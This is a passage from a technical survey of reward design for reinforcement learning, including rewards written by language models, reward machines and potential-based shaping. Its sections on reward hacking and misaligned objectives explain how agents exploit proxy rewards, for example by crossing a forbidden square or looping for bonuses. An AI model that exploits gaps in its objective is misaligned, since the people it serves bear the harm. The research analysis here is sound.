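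Keddouri and colleagues also took a trained team that succeeded 80% of the time and continued its training with weights for a new instruction. For "avoid collisions", the model gave a weight of 0 to each agent's closeness to a landmark, 2 to covering all the landmarks and 5 to avoiding collisions. Success fell to 0.5%, even though these weights look sensible. Two other instructions reduced it to zero. They conclude that it is safer not to change the reward late in training.

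Two sets of weights can also look very different but rank behaviour in much the same way. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses an algorithm, not a language model, to fit weights for eight named features of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In one set the weight on tilt is −18.02, a heavy penalty, and in another it is 0.08, a tiny reward. The two sets score 0.88 and 0.85 on a measure of how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a reference ranking. One reason is that features often vary together. A spacecraft that tilts badly is also more likely to crash, so a penalty for crashing can largely replace a penalty for tilting. A reviewer therefore can't judge a weight without looking at the others.

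### A fixed list of features with free code

The Decision-Language Model comes close to this format but gives the language model considerably more freedom. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present it in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*. They developed it with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers can also phone the women, but there are far too few workers to call everyone. The policy selects whom to call, and the reward determines whose engagement counts most.

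People fix the list of features, which are yes-or-no facts such as whether a woman is in the oldest age group. Google's Gemini Pro then writes the reward as free-form code that can use only these features. The model chooses which features to use, how to combine them and what numbers to multiply them by, with no limits on the numbers.

Free code adds less here than it would in a robot task. Each woman has one combination of yes-or-no answers, so any formula just assigns one number to each combination. In one example the model wrote a term with s², where s is 1 if the woman is engaged and 0 if not, so squaring it changes nothing. Code can still use combinations of features, such as age together with education, which people would otherwise have to write as separate features. With 20 yes-or-no features there are more than a million complete combinations, too many to give each one its own weight.

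Behari and colleagues tested 16 requests in a simulation based on data from 7,668 mothers. For each request, they wrote the intended reward and hid it from the model. On a scale where calling women at random scores 0 and training on the intended reward scores 1, the model's first attempts averaged 0.87. The average rose to 0.93 when the model could compare outcomes for different groups and revise its rewards. The existing reward, which treats all women equally, scored 0.57. ARMMAN has not used the system to assign real calls.

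The model chose some features poorly despite the high scores. Precision, the share of the chosen features that belonged to the intended reward, ranged from 0.97 for one request to 0.04 for a request about women who are "technically challenged". The intended reward for that request favoured women who use a husband's or family's phone, but one of the model's first attempts also included illiteracy and a preference for evening calls. Behari and colleagues suggest that the policy still did reasonably well because the wrong features were correlated with the right ones.

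The numbers can also be wrong. For a request to favour older women, the intended reward was 2.1 for an engaged woman in the oldest group and 0.1 for any other engaged woman, a ratio of 21 to 1. The model's published first attempt had a ratio of about 1.7 to 1, and its revision reduced this to 1.2 to 1. A reviewer could spot the difference immediately if someone had written down how strong the preference should be.

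### What no choice of weights can separate

The restriction to weighted sums has an exact cost. The expected return of a policy π under the reward Σ w_i·f_i is

E[ Σ_t γ^t · Σ_i w_i·f_i(s_t, a_t) ]

The weights stay the same throughout an episode, so they can move outside the sum over time:

Σ_i w_i · E[ Σ_t γ^t · f_i(s_t, a_t) ] = Σ_i w_i·μ_i(π)

Here μ_i(π) is the expected discounted total of feature i, which depends on the policy but not on the weights. If two policies have the same total for every feature, they have the same return for every choice of weights, so neither a wider range for the weights nor a better language model to choose them would give the policies different returns.

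Suppose the key-and-door task has a pillar between the key and the door. The key, pillar, door and goal lie on a straight line, so passing the pillar on the left or the right gives mirror-image paths. The owner has just varnished the square to the right of the pillar and doesn't want the agent to step on it.

On either route the agent picks up the key on step 5, passes the pillar on step 9, opens the door on step 14 and reaches the goal on step 24. With γ = 0.99, the discounted totals on both routes are 17.5 for `has_key` and 9.2 for `door_open`. The three closeness features also match, because at every step the agent is equally far from the key, the door and the goal on both routes. The task reward is the same too, since the agent earns it on step 24 either way.

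A sixth feature would solve the problem. If `varnish` is −1 when the agent is on the wet square and 0 otherwise, its discounted total is −0.92 for the right-hand route and 0 for the left-hand one. Any positive weight on it makes the left-hand route better, whatever the other five weights are.

Two further limits apply even when the totals differ. If the weights can't be negative and one policy has at least as high a total as another on every feature, no weights make the second policy better. A weighted sum also can't rank a random mix of two policies above both of them. Suppose the owner wants the agent to choose a side at random in each episode so that the floor wears evenly. With one feature for passing on the left and one for passing on the right, the random policy's totals lie halfway between those of the two fixed policies. Its return is the average of their returns, so it can never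 be the only optimal policy.

These limits matter because it's easy to mistake a missing feature for a badly chosen weight. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses language models to write rewards for a racing game. The paper took rewards that had produced poor drivers and adjusted only their weights to match a reward that had produced a good driver. This can improve the driving, but the paper reports that it is not always enough.

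### When a feature that matters is missing

In the varnish example the two routes are equally long, so an agent without the sixth feature might happen to take the left one. If the right-hand route were slightly shorter and the reward favoured finishing sooner, the agent would take it every time, however much damage it did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the general case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

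In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot pursues an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person. The attributes share limited resources, so reducing one slightly always allows a slight increase in another. Each attribute has a minimum, and the robot's objective rises with every attribute it includes.

Under these assumptions, if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could trade some of it for more of an attribute in the objective, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

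One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four attributes. Each attribute must be at least 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for diversity and well-being, for a utility of 18.8. If its objective includes only revenue and engagement, it shifts resources towards them. Utility may at first rise to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are 0, by which point utility has fallen to 14.1.

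A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad for the person, and an unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that utility must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient. It typically holds because returns diminish, so each further gain in revenue is worth less while the sacrifices made for it do more harm.

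The key-and-door task doesn't meet all these assumptions. The damage to the floor is limited, and giving up the floor doesn't always gain the agent anything. The theorems are most relevant to open-ended tasks in which an agent can keep trading one thing for another.

### Why a smaller set of rewards can still be hacked

Five bounded weights rule out many strange rewards that an arbitrary program could express, but the remaining rewards may still be open to hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove that almost any reward that differs from the true one can be hacked, in a strict sense of the word.

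Two reward functions are called hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and a policy that scores higher than another on the written reward can never score lower than it on the true one.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A reward that pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth 2 to the owner.

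If the robot can act at random, even the safe case is no longer safe. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with a probability of 10% and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom gives the first policy 0.1 and the second 0, but to the owner the first is worth 0.1 and the second 1.

The general theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable and rewards are Markov. It considers all policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. Two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds when the policies are limited to those close to optimal, or to those that are nearly deterministic.

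If the owner cares about the varnish and none of the fixed features measures it, every weighted sum gives the two routes the same return, while the true reward gives them different returns. No weighted sum then ranks all policies as the true reward does. Every choice of weights is therefore hackable, except a useless one that gives all policies the same return, such as all zeros.

A smaller set of policies does help. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set, such as all deterministic policies, some unhackable reward exists that isn't equivalent to the true one and doesn't treat all policies alike. The proof requires only that at least two of the policies behave differently. They don't prove that a weighted sum of the available features will be such a reward.

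A hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking, because the agent may never find the policies on which the written and true rewards disagree. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and later work has loosened it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the written reward correlates with the true one. Hacking occurs when optimising the written reward produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

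By this standard, an agent can walk over the varnish without hacking the reward. Suppose the owner's current agent avoids the varnish but takes 60 steps, which gives a true return of 0.99^59, or about 0.55. A new agent takes 24 steps and crosses the wet square, which the owner counts as a loss of 0.1. Its true return is about 0.79 − 0.09 = 0.70, so the owner is better off than before, though not as well off as with an agent that passes on the left in 24 steps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same looser definition and proves that, under its assumptions, the rewards its repair method produces are not hackable.

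### Adding features when a gap appears

A person can add a feature when the agent does something unwanted that no existing feature measures, as Yu and colleagues did for their real robot arm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this reply some theoretical support. They consider a person who can replace the robot's objective at regular intervals. If the objective always includes the attributes that matter most to the person at that moment, relative to the resources they use, then small improvements in the objective also benefit the person. This requires a robot that doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly between updates. It also requires a person whose gains diminish smoothly and who knows which attributes currently matter most. If the robot may be wasteful, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

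Another remedy is to have the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but such a robot is hard to build when nobody has listed the attributes it should leave alone.

A language model can help look for missing features. In *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of variables as a search problem. Their reward observation space consists of the state variables that a reward uses and the operations it applies to them. GPT-4 looks for different variables in odd-numbered rounds, or whenever the best reward so far has a low success rate. Otherwise it keeps the variables and changes the operations.

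A table records how often GPT-4 has used each variable and how much credit the variable has earned. Each reward's success rate is split equally among its variables, so if a reward with four variables leads to 80% success, each gets a credit of 0.2. The prompt encourages GPT-4 to try variables with high credit and few uses. This is crude because a useless variable gets as much credit as a useful one in the same reward, but over many rewards the useful ones should end up with more.

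Heng and colleagues compared their system with Eureka on 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, using the same number of rewards for each system. Theirs did better on 9 tasks, equally well on 5 and slightly worse on 6. They think the threshold below which a success rate counted as low was too high on those six, so the model spent too long choosing variables. They retested two of the six with a lower threshold, and their system scored higher than Eureka on both, with 0.54 against 0.50 and 1.00 against 0.96.

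In their system the language model still writes the whole reward, but someone who prefers fixed features could use the first half of the method. The model would propose a variable, a person would turn it into a scaled, named feature, and the validator would check one more name. The existing weights would need to be rechecked, because the new feature changes how much each one counts in the total.

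The search has two limitations. It can only choose from variables that the simulator already records, so the model can't suggest which square is wet if the simulator doesn't track it. Even if that variable were available, it would earn no special credit, because the search favors variables that help the agent succeed by the existing measure, and an agent that ruins the varnish reaches the goal just as often as one that doesn't. The search therefore won't detect the damage, and someone has to inspect the floor to find it.

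## Formats in between: named modules and separately tuned weights

Some formats fix the outer structure of the reward and let the language model write code within it. The model may write named pieces for a weighted sum, let an optimisation algorithm set the numbers, or describe the task as a small diagram of stages and events.

### A pool of reward modules

Eureka carries a complete program from one round to the next, whereas MLREF, by Liu and colleagues, keeps a pool of named modules and builds each reward function as a temporary combination of up to five of them.

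The language model first writes notes on the task, including ways an agent might seem to make progress without ever finishing. It also lists the simulator's variables, which helps catch modules that refer to nonexistent ones. It then writes specifications for four to six modules, followed by the code for each.

After each round of training, the model reviews the results and proposes changes to the pool. It can add, delete, modify or rewrite a module, and it gives a reason for each change. Modifying a module changes its code but not its specification, for example to rescale an `approach` module that outweighs the others. Rewriting changes the specification too, for example to give `approach` a new input. A rewritten module keeps its name, so a reviewer who follows `approach` through the rounds has to check that it still measures the same thing.

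In each round, MLREF tests three versions of the pool in parallel. It discards any version whose agent scores more than a set margin below the best result so far, and merges the modules of the others. If two modules have the same name, it keeps the one that performed better. If all three versions fail, MLREF rolls back to the previous pool and shows the language model what went wrong. By contrast, *R²E* (2026), which evolves whole programs and keeps the best as reference points, lists learning from failed rewards as an open question.

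### Weights from two sources

MLREF bases half of each weight on the language model's opinion and half on a measurement. For the first half, the model proposes weights, and MLREF scales them to add up to 1. For the second half, MLREF measures how closely each module's reward followed the agent's performance during training. It smooths both curves and calculates their correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Since a reward may take time to improve behaviour, it also compares the reward with performance up to ten steps later and keeps the highest correlation. It does the same for the changes in the two curves and averages the two results. The weight of module i is then

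w_i = ½·p_i + ½·exp(c_i / 0.25) / Σ_j exp(c_j / 0.25)

where p_i is the module's share of the model's proposed weights and c_i is its correlation. MLREF also averages both quantities over rounds so that the weights don't jump about. When it chooses which modules to use, it gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

Suppose the key-and-door task has a fifth module, `varnish`, which returns −1 on the wet square, and that the agents in one round learn to reach the goal by crossing that square. With made-up correlations, and without the averaging over rounds, the weights would be:

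| Module | Model's share | Correlation | Share from correlation | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `key_pickup` | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| `door_opening` | 0.13 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| `approach` | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| `goal` | 0.51 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| `varnish` | 0.25 | −0.8 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

As the agents get better at reaching the goal, they also cross the varnish more often, so the correlation for `varnish` is negative and its weight falls by half. The module does hinder success as the fitness measure defines it, because that measure doesn't include the floor. Any method that tunes weights by a fitness measure can weaken a module that protects something the measure leaves out. A person should therefore set the weights of such modules by hand and let the algorithm tune only the rest.

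A high correlation doesn't show that a module helped, either. Agents that reach the goal more often also pick up the key more often, whether or not they learned to do so from the bonus for the key.

### What MLREF gained

Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 simulated robot tasks, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. MLREF had nine rounds of three versions, repeated three times, for a total of 81 training runs, and the other systems had 80 each. They then retrained agents on each system's best reward with five new seeds.

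On the seven tasks classed as locomotion, MLREF averaged 3.29 on a scale where the human reward scores 1. This was 25.2% higher than RF-Agent's 2.63, and Eureka averaged 2.14. On ten manipulation tasks, MLREF averaged 0.708, which was 6.6% higher than Eureka's 0.664, and RF-Agent averaged 0.651.

MLREF came first on only four of the seven locomotion tasks and two of the ten manipulation tasks, so a few large wins account for its lead. The largest was on the cabinet task that also inflated RF-Agent's average, where MLREF scored 0.997 and RF-Agent 0.701. Without that task, all three systems average roughly 1.5 to 1.7 on locomotion, too close to rank. MLREF also did badly on some tasks, including one that involves turning an object in a robot hand, where it scored 11.75 with a standard deviation of 9.69, while Eureka scored 17.11.

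On three tasks, Liu and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Four-legged robot | Stacking blocks | Opening a bottle | Average share of full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MLREF | 12.47 | 0.313 | 0.987 | 100% |
| No module pool | 11.51 | 0.085 | 0.988 | 73.2% |
| Language model sets the weights alone | 11.68 | 0.044 | 0.829 | 63.9% |
| No written reflection | 9.58 | 0.057 | 0.639 | 53.3% |
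| GPT-4o instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.77 | 0.101 | 0.041 | 40.9% |

Much of the drop in the last column comes from stacking blocks, where even the full system's score varied widely between seeds. On the other two tasks, MLREF keeps 96% of its score without the pool and 89% when the language model sets the weights alone. The benefit of the pool, MLREF's main idea, is therefore uncertain. The choice of language model and the written reflection seem to matter more.

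The pool may still make the search steadier. Liu and colleagues found that the full system's best reward during the search was also its best in the final test on all three tasks, while the reduced versions often chose rewards that did worse when retrained.

### Taking the numbers away from the language model

A language model can often tell from a task description that holding the key matters, but not how large the bonus should be. With the flat bonus for each step the agent holds the key, standing still becomes better than finishing once the bonus passes a threshold just above 0.01 per step. The code doesn't show this threshold, but a search that trains agents with several bonus values will find it.

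*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (URDP; Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the work on these grounds. The language model writes the terms of the reward, and Bayesian optimisation sets the numbers. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the values tried so far and their scores, then uses it to pick the values with the best prospect of beating the highest score. It trains an agent with those values and updates the statistical model with the result. Once this search has found good numbers, the language model revises the terms and the process repeats.

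URDP also tries to avoid wasted training runs. The language model writes several rewards at once, and a term that appears in only a few of them counts as uncertain. URDP drops rewards whose terms duplicate another reward's terms. When it tunes the numbers for uncertain terms, it stays closer to the best values found so far. On the nine robot tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator, this matched or beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation with 80% as many training runs.

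Yang and colleagues tested URDP on 35 tasks with DeepSeek-V3. URDP needed about half as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best reward. On six robot-arm tasks, its success rate was 79.2%, compared with 44.9% for Eureka and 55.4% for Text2Reward.

Yang and colleagues also examined cases in which Eureka's results got worse during its search, which they put at 23% for the Isaac Gym tasks. In 75% of these cases, the language model had changed only the numbers, not the terms. On a humanoid task, it kept returning to the same few values without making progress. These findings suggest that the model is weak at tuning, but the evidence would be more convincing if Yang and colleagues had also reported how often changing only the numbers improved the result.

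A more direct test kept the division of work but had the language model, DeepSeek-V3, tune the numbers. With the same number of training runs on six tasks, it did worse than Bayesian optimisation. DeepSeek-V3 is old by now, and a newer model would probably make better guesses, but it would still have to guess because the right numbers depend on how training turns out.

*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, by Mo (2026), introduces a variant called CoUR. It tunes the numbers inside each term separately, using a measure of how well that term serves its own purpose, and then combines the terms with tuned weights. This makes each search smaller, but conflicts between terms can't be detected until the last step. For example, a bonus for holding the key looks best on its own when the agent never lets go of the key, and the agent's failure to walk to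 the goal becomes apparent only when the terms are combined.

Mo reports that Bayesian optimisation reached good numbers 35% faster than the language model did on the Isaac Gym tasks. CoUR's method and much of the paper's wording closely match URDP's, so this is weak as independent confirmation. The two papers also disagree about the older systems:

| Tasks and source | Human reward | Eureka | Text2Reward | New system |
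|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym, Yang and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.61 | 1.55 | 3.42 |
| Isaac Gym, Mo | 1.00 | 2.66 | 2.78 | 5.62 |
| Two-handed tasks, Yang and colleagues | 45.9% | 46.6% | 45.2% | 67.5% |
| Two-handed tasks, Mo | 45.9% | 55.3% | 56.9% | 65.6% |

Eureka's score on the same nine Isaac Gym tasks is 1.61 in one paper and 2.66 in the other. A different language model or budget could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a new system's score can be compared only with other scores from the same paper.

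Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) also separate structure from numbers in their system, R*, but they set the numbers by comparing behaviour. The language model changes reward programs made of modules, and R* swaps modules between them. The model also writes five critic functions that each judge which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. R* keeps the judgements on which at least three critics agree and adjusts the numbers until the reward ranks behaviour the same way. If every critic must choose one of the two, at least three will always agree, so the vote filters out doubtful cases only if critics can return a tie. All five may also share a mistake, because the same language model wrote them.

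On eight robot tasks, agents trained on R*'s rewards learned faster and succeeded more often than those trained on Eureka's. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) had earlier used a similar idea. The language model proposes the form of the reward, and the method then uses disagreements over rankings to correct the reward's numerical parameters.

### Reward machines

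A reward machine represents the order of a task's stages, which a weighted sum of modules does not do by itself. It consists of a few states, each standing for a stage of the task, and a list of events that move the machine from one state to another. In the simplest version, each move has a fixed reward.

Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had GPT-4o write reward machines from task descriptions. A second prompt asked a model to criticise each draft, and a person could add comments. For DoorKey, three rounds of this produced a correct machine without human help:

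| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Agent has the key | Holding key | 0.2 |
| Holding key | Agent no longer has the key | Start | −0.2 |
| Holding key | Door is open | Door open | 0.3 |
| Door open | Agent is at the goal | Finished | 1.0 |

The agent receives these rewards on top of the task reward. The penalty for dropping the key equals the bonus for picking it up. Because of the discount, an agent that only picks up and drops the key still gains about 0.1 in total. With a pickup bonus that has no memory or penalty, it would gain about 10.

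The machine's state is its memory. To make the agent shut the door, the owner can add a "door shut" state, which the machine enters when the agent closes the door behind it and leaves for "door open" if the agent reopens it. Reaching the goal could then give a reward of 1.0 from "door shut" and 0.7 from "door open". The rule against passing both pillars on the right needs one extra state, to record that the agent passed the first pillar on the right.

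The reward is Markov again if the state includes both the environment's state and the machine's, so standard learning algorithms work if the agent can observe both. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give the agent a numerical encoding of a short description of the current stage, such as "pick up a blue key". When they trained one agent on several tasks at once, the machine's rewards worked less well without this information.

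A reward machine can't do everything that a program can. For example, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) note in *RM-VLM* that it can't count. It can have separate states for one, two and three keys, but it can't keep a running total with no upper limit.

### Temporal logic

Temporal logic also describes order and memory, but with formulas instead of a diagram. The operator "eventually" means that something happens at some point, and "always" means that it holds at every step. The owner's wish could be written as

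eventually(at goal) and always(at goal → door shut)

where the arrow means "only if". A program can convert formulas like this into reward machines. Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and deadlines, such as coming within one square of the goal in the first 30 steps, and *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) brings the two formats together.

Language models can write these formulas too. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses a grammar to constrain what the model writes, and in *ReasonSTL* (2026), a model uses tools to write signal temporal logic. A grammatical formula can still mean the wrong thing. For example, the second half of "Eventually(at goal) and eventually(door shut)" is true before the agent has done anything, because the door is shut when the episode begins.

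A formula defines success but doesn't determine how much reward to give at each stage. Parac and colleagues calculate those amounts from the machine, so the language model doesn't have to choose them. For each state, they compute the reward still ahead, discounted by the number of moves needed to reach it, and they reward the agent for reaching states where this value is higher.

### How well language models write the machines

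Parac and colleagues gave the language model Gemma-4-31B descriptions of 12 tasks, ten times each. In 114 of the 120 attempts, the machine it wrote treated every possible sequence of events the same way an expert's did. The other six were malformed, so a validator could have rejected them. When Parac and colleagues supplied the list of events, all 120 were correct. But they trained their agents on the expert-written machines, so their reported success rates don't test the generated ones.

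Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained agents on generated machines. With these machines, a standard learning algorithm solved three grid tasks harder than DoorKey, but it made no progress without them, even with an exploration bonus. In a game similar to Minecraft, an agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond.

Some of the machines needed human help. On one grid task, the model left out the possibility that the agent could drop the key. On the Meta-World robot tasks, the agents learned to grasp the object but not to move it to its destination. A person had to rescale the rewards but did not change the events, which fits the evidence that language models are better at choosing what to reward than at deciding how large the reward should be.

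The fixed format makes some mistakes easy to find. Creus Castanyer and colleagues require that no loop through a machine's states has a positive total reward. They report that all their machines comply, but the one they print for Meta-World does not. It gives a reward of 0.2 for coming near the object and 0.4 for grasping it, but subtracts only 0.4 for dropping it and returns to the start. A robot could gain 0.2 each time it approached, grasped and dropped the object. A short program can find every such loop by adding up the rewards, which is not possible in general for a free-form reward program.

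The machine printed for the Minecraft-like game has a different fault. It lists rewards for getting stone, iron and a diamond, but attaches them to moves between states that the machine doesn't contain. As printed, it would reward only getting wood. This may be a printing error, since the agent did learn the whole task, but a validator that checks the list of rewards against the list of moves would catch it.

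### What a reviewer can trace

For each round, MLREF can show which modules the language model changed, its reasons, the weights, and how each module's reward developed during training. If `door_opening` changed in round four and success then rose, a reviewer still couldn't tell whether that change was the cause, because the same version of the pool may include other changes and MLREF also recalculates the weights. To find out, the reviewer would have to undo that one change and train again.

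URDP makes it easier to tell why two results differ. The reward terms stay fixed while Bayesian optimisation tunes their weights, so any difference comes from the weights or from chance. But the algorithm doesn't output a reason for choosing a weight of 0.31 over 0.40, so a reviewer can judge that choice only by the scores.

A reviewer can tell from the list of inputs in a module's specification what the module can't depend on. If `approach` receives only the positions of the agent and its target, its output can't depend on the state of the door. The specification is less informative about what the code does with its inputs. For example, "1 for each square nearer to the target" could describe code that subtracts nothing when the agent moves away. Such a module would reward walking back and forth, and a reviewer would have to read or test the code to notice.

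Reward machines have the same weak point in the code that detects events. One machine in *ARM-FM* has an event called `entered_goal_room`, but its function only checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid. This works only if the goal room is always there. Other definitions of a reward machine allow more hidden code. In *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026), each state selects an entire reward function instead of a fixed number, so the diagram shows the order of the stages but not what each one rewards.

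Errors in detecting events can cause a task to fail even when the machine is correct. Parac and colleagues used a model that interprets images to decide which events had occurred. In one task, a robot had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. With perfect detection, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. When the machine treated the image model's answers as certain, success fell to 16%. Success rose to only 53% when the system instead kept a probability for each state of the machine and allowed for the image model's known error rates.

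## When an added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged

A flat bonus for holding the key changes the best behaviour once it passes a threshold, which depends on the discount factor and the task reward. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping term that has no such threshold. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they build it from a potential Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising the state is:

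F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step and s′ is the state after it. The agent gains reward for moving to a clearly more promising state and loses reward for moving to a less promising one.

In the key-and-door task, Φ might be 0 at first, 0.3 once the agent has the key, 0.6 once the door is open, and 0 again when the episode is over. Suppose the agent takes a shortest route, with the key on step 5, the door on step 12 and the goal on step 20:

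| Steps | Event | Shaping term at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Walking to the key | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Picking up the key | 0.99 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.297 | 0.2853 |
| 6–11 | Walking to the door | 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003 | −0.0167 |
| 12 | Opening the door | 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.294 | 0.2632 |
| 13–19 | Walking to the goal | 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.006 | −0.0361 |
| 20 | Reaching the goal | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | −0.4957 |

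The last column adds up to exactly 0. The agent gets immediate feedback for the key and the door, but its return is still 0.83, the same as with the task reward alone.

Standing still with the key brings a penalty of 0.003 per step, and over an endless episode the discounted penalties cancel the 0.297 reward for picking it up. Dropping the key brings a penalty of 0.3, which is discounted to 0.297 if it comes on the next step, so picking the key up and dropping it again also adds nothing. The reward machine for DoorKey in *ARM-FM* comes close to this form, but it lacks the factor γ and the small penalty for each step in between, so an agent can still gain a little by picking up the key and dropping it.

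### Why the potentials cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_T. With the shaping term, its return is

G′ = Σ γ^t·[r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)], for t from 0 to T − 1

The task rewards add up to the original return G. The potentials form the sum

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + … + [γ^T·Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1)·Φ(s_{T−1})]

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and only its two ends remain:

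G′ = G + γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the potential is 0 where the episode ends, this becomes G′ = G − Φ(s_0). The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount, and a policy that was 0.05 short of the best one is still 0.05 short. In an endless episode, the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) shrinks to 0 as long as Φ is bounded.

The same argument works from any state in the middle of an episode. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, state the theorem that shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s). Since every action in a state loses the same amount, the best action stays the same.

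The proof holds even if Φ is a poor guide to the task. For example, a language model could give the highest potential to the corner farthest from the key without changing which policies are optimal.

### No other form is safe everywhere

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. If a shaping term can't be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), adding it leads to a worse policy for some combination of environment and task reward. The term may still be harmless in a particular environment.

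In the original grid, for example, a bonus of 0.01 per step for holding the key is harmless. Suppose a trapdoor in front of the goal now ends half of all attempts before the agent gets there. Without the bonus, an agent one step from the goal should still go ahead, because a 50% chance of a reward of 1 is better than 0. With the bonus, going ahead is worth 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51 and standing still is worth 1.00. The trapdoor makes the bonus harmful, even though the bonus and the reward for reaching the goal are the same as before.

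A reviewer who knows that a term has the right form can therefore rule out a change in the optimal policy without knowing how the environment works. For any other term, the reviewer has to consider what the agent could do in that environment.

### Endings, discounts and changing potentials

In the formula for G′, the leftover term γ^T·Φ(s_T) depends on where the episode ends, which the agent can influence. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

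Grześ solves this by keeping the shaping term on the last step but setting the potential of the final state to 0. The last step then subtracts the potential the agent has accumulated. Leaving out the shaping term on the last step wouldn't work, because the states just before the two endings could have equally misleading potentials.

The same applies when a step limit ends the episode. The state where the limit cuts off an episode has a potential of 0 in that episode and its ordinary potential in all others. But if the learning algorithm treats the limit as an interruption and adds an estimate of the reward still to come, the state keeps its ordinary potential because the episode hasn't really ended.

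The shaping term must also use the same discount factor, γ, as the agent. People sometimes leave it out, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). Suppose the potential is the number of subgoals completed, so it is 2 when the agent has the key and has opened the door, and 0 at the end. Without γ, standing still gives 0 and finishing gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent should never finish. If the shaping term includes γ = 0.99, standing still gives −0.02 per step, which adds up to −2 with discounting if the agent never moves. Finishing still gives −1, so it is better by 1, as it was without shaping.

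A potential may change during training, for example because a language model revises it. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the term is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in the two states. The number subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the number that it received credit for on arriving. Suppose the agent picks up the key when this is worth 0.3, and the model lowers the value to 0.1 before the next step. If the code then subtracts 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 stays in the return.

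Algorithms that learn from stored experience need a different precaution, because they mix steps from before and after the potential was revised. They can recompute all the stored shaping terms with the latest potential, which avoids the outdated rewards that caused problems for Keddouri and colleagues.

For teams of agents, the corresponding guarantee is that the added reward leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko's form of added reward also preserves these equilibria, but Grześ shows that a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can create new ones.

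### A language model's progress score as the potential

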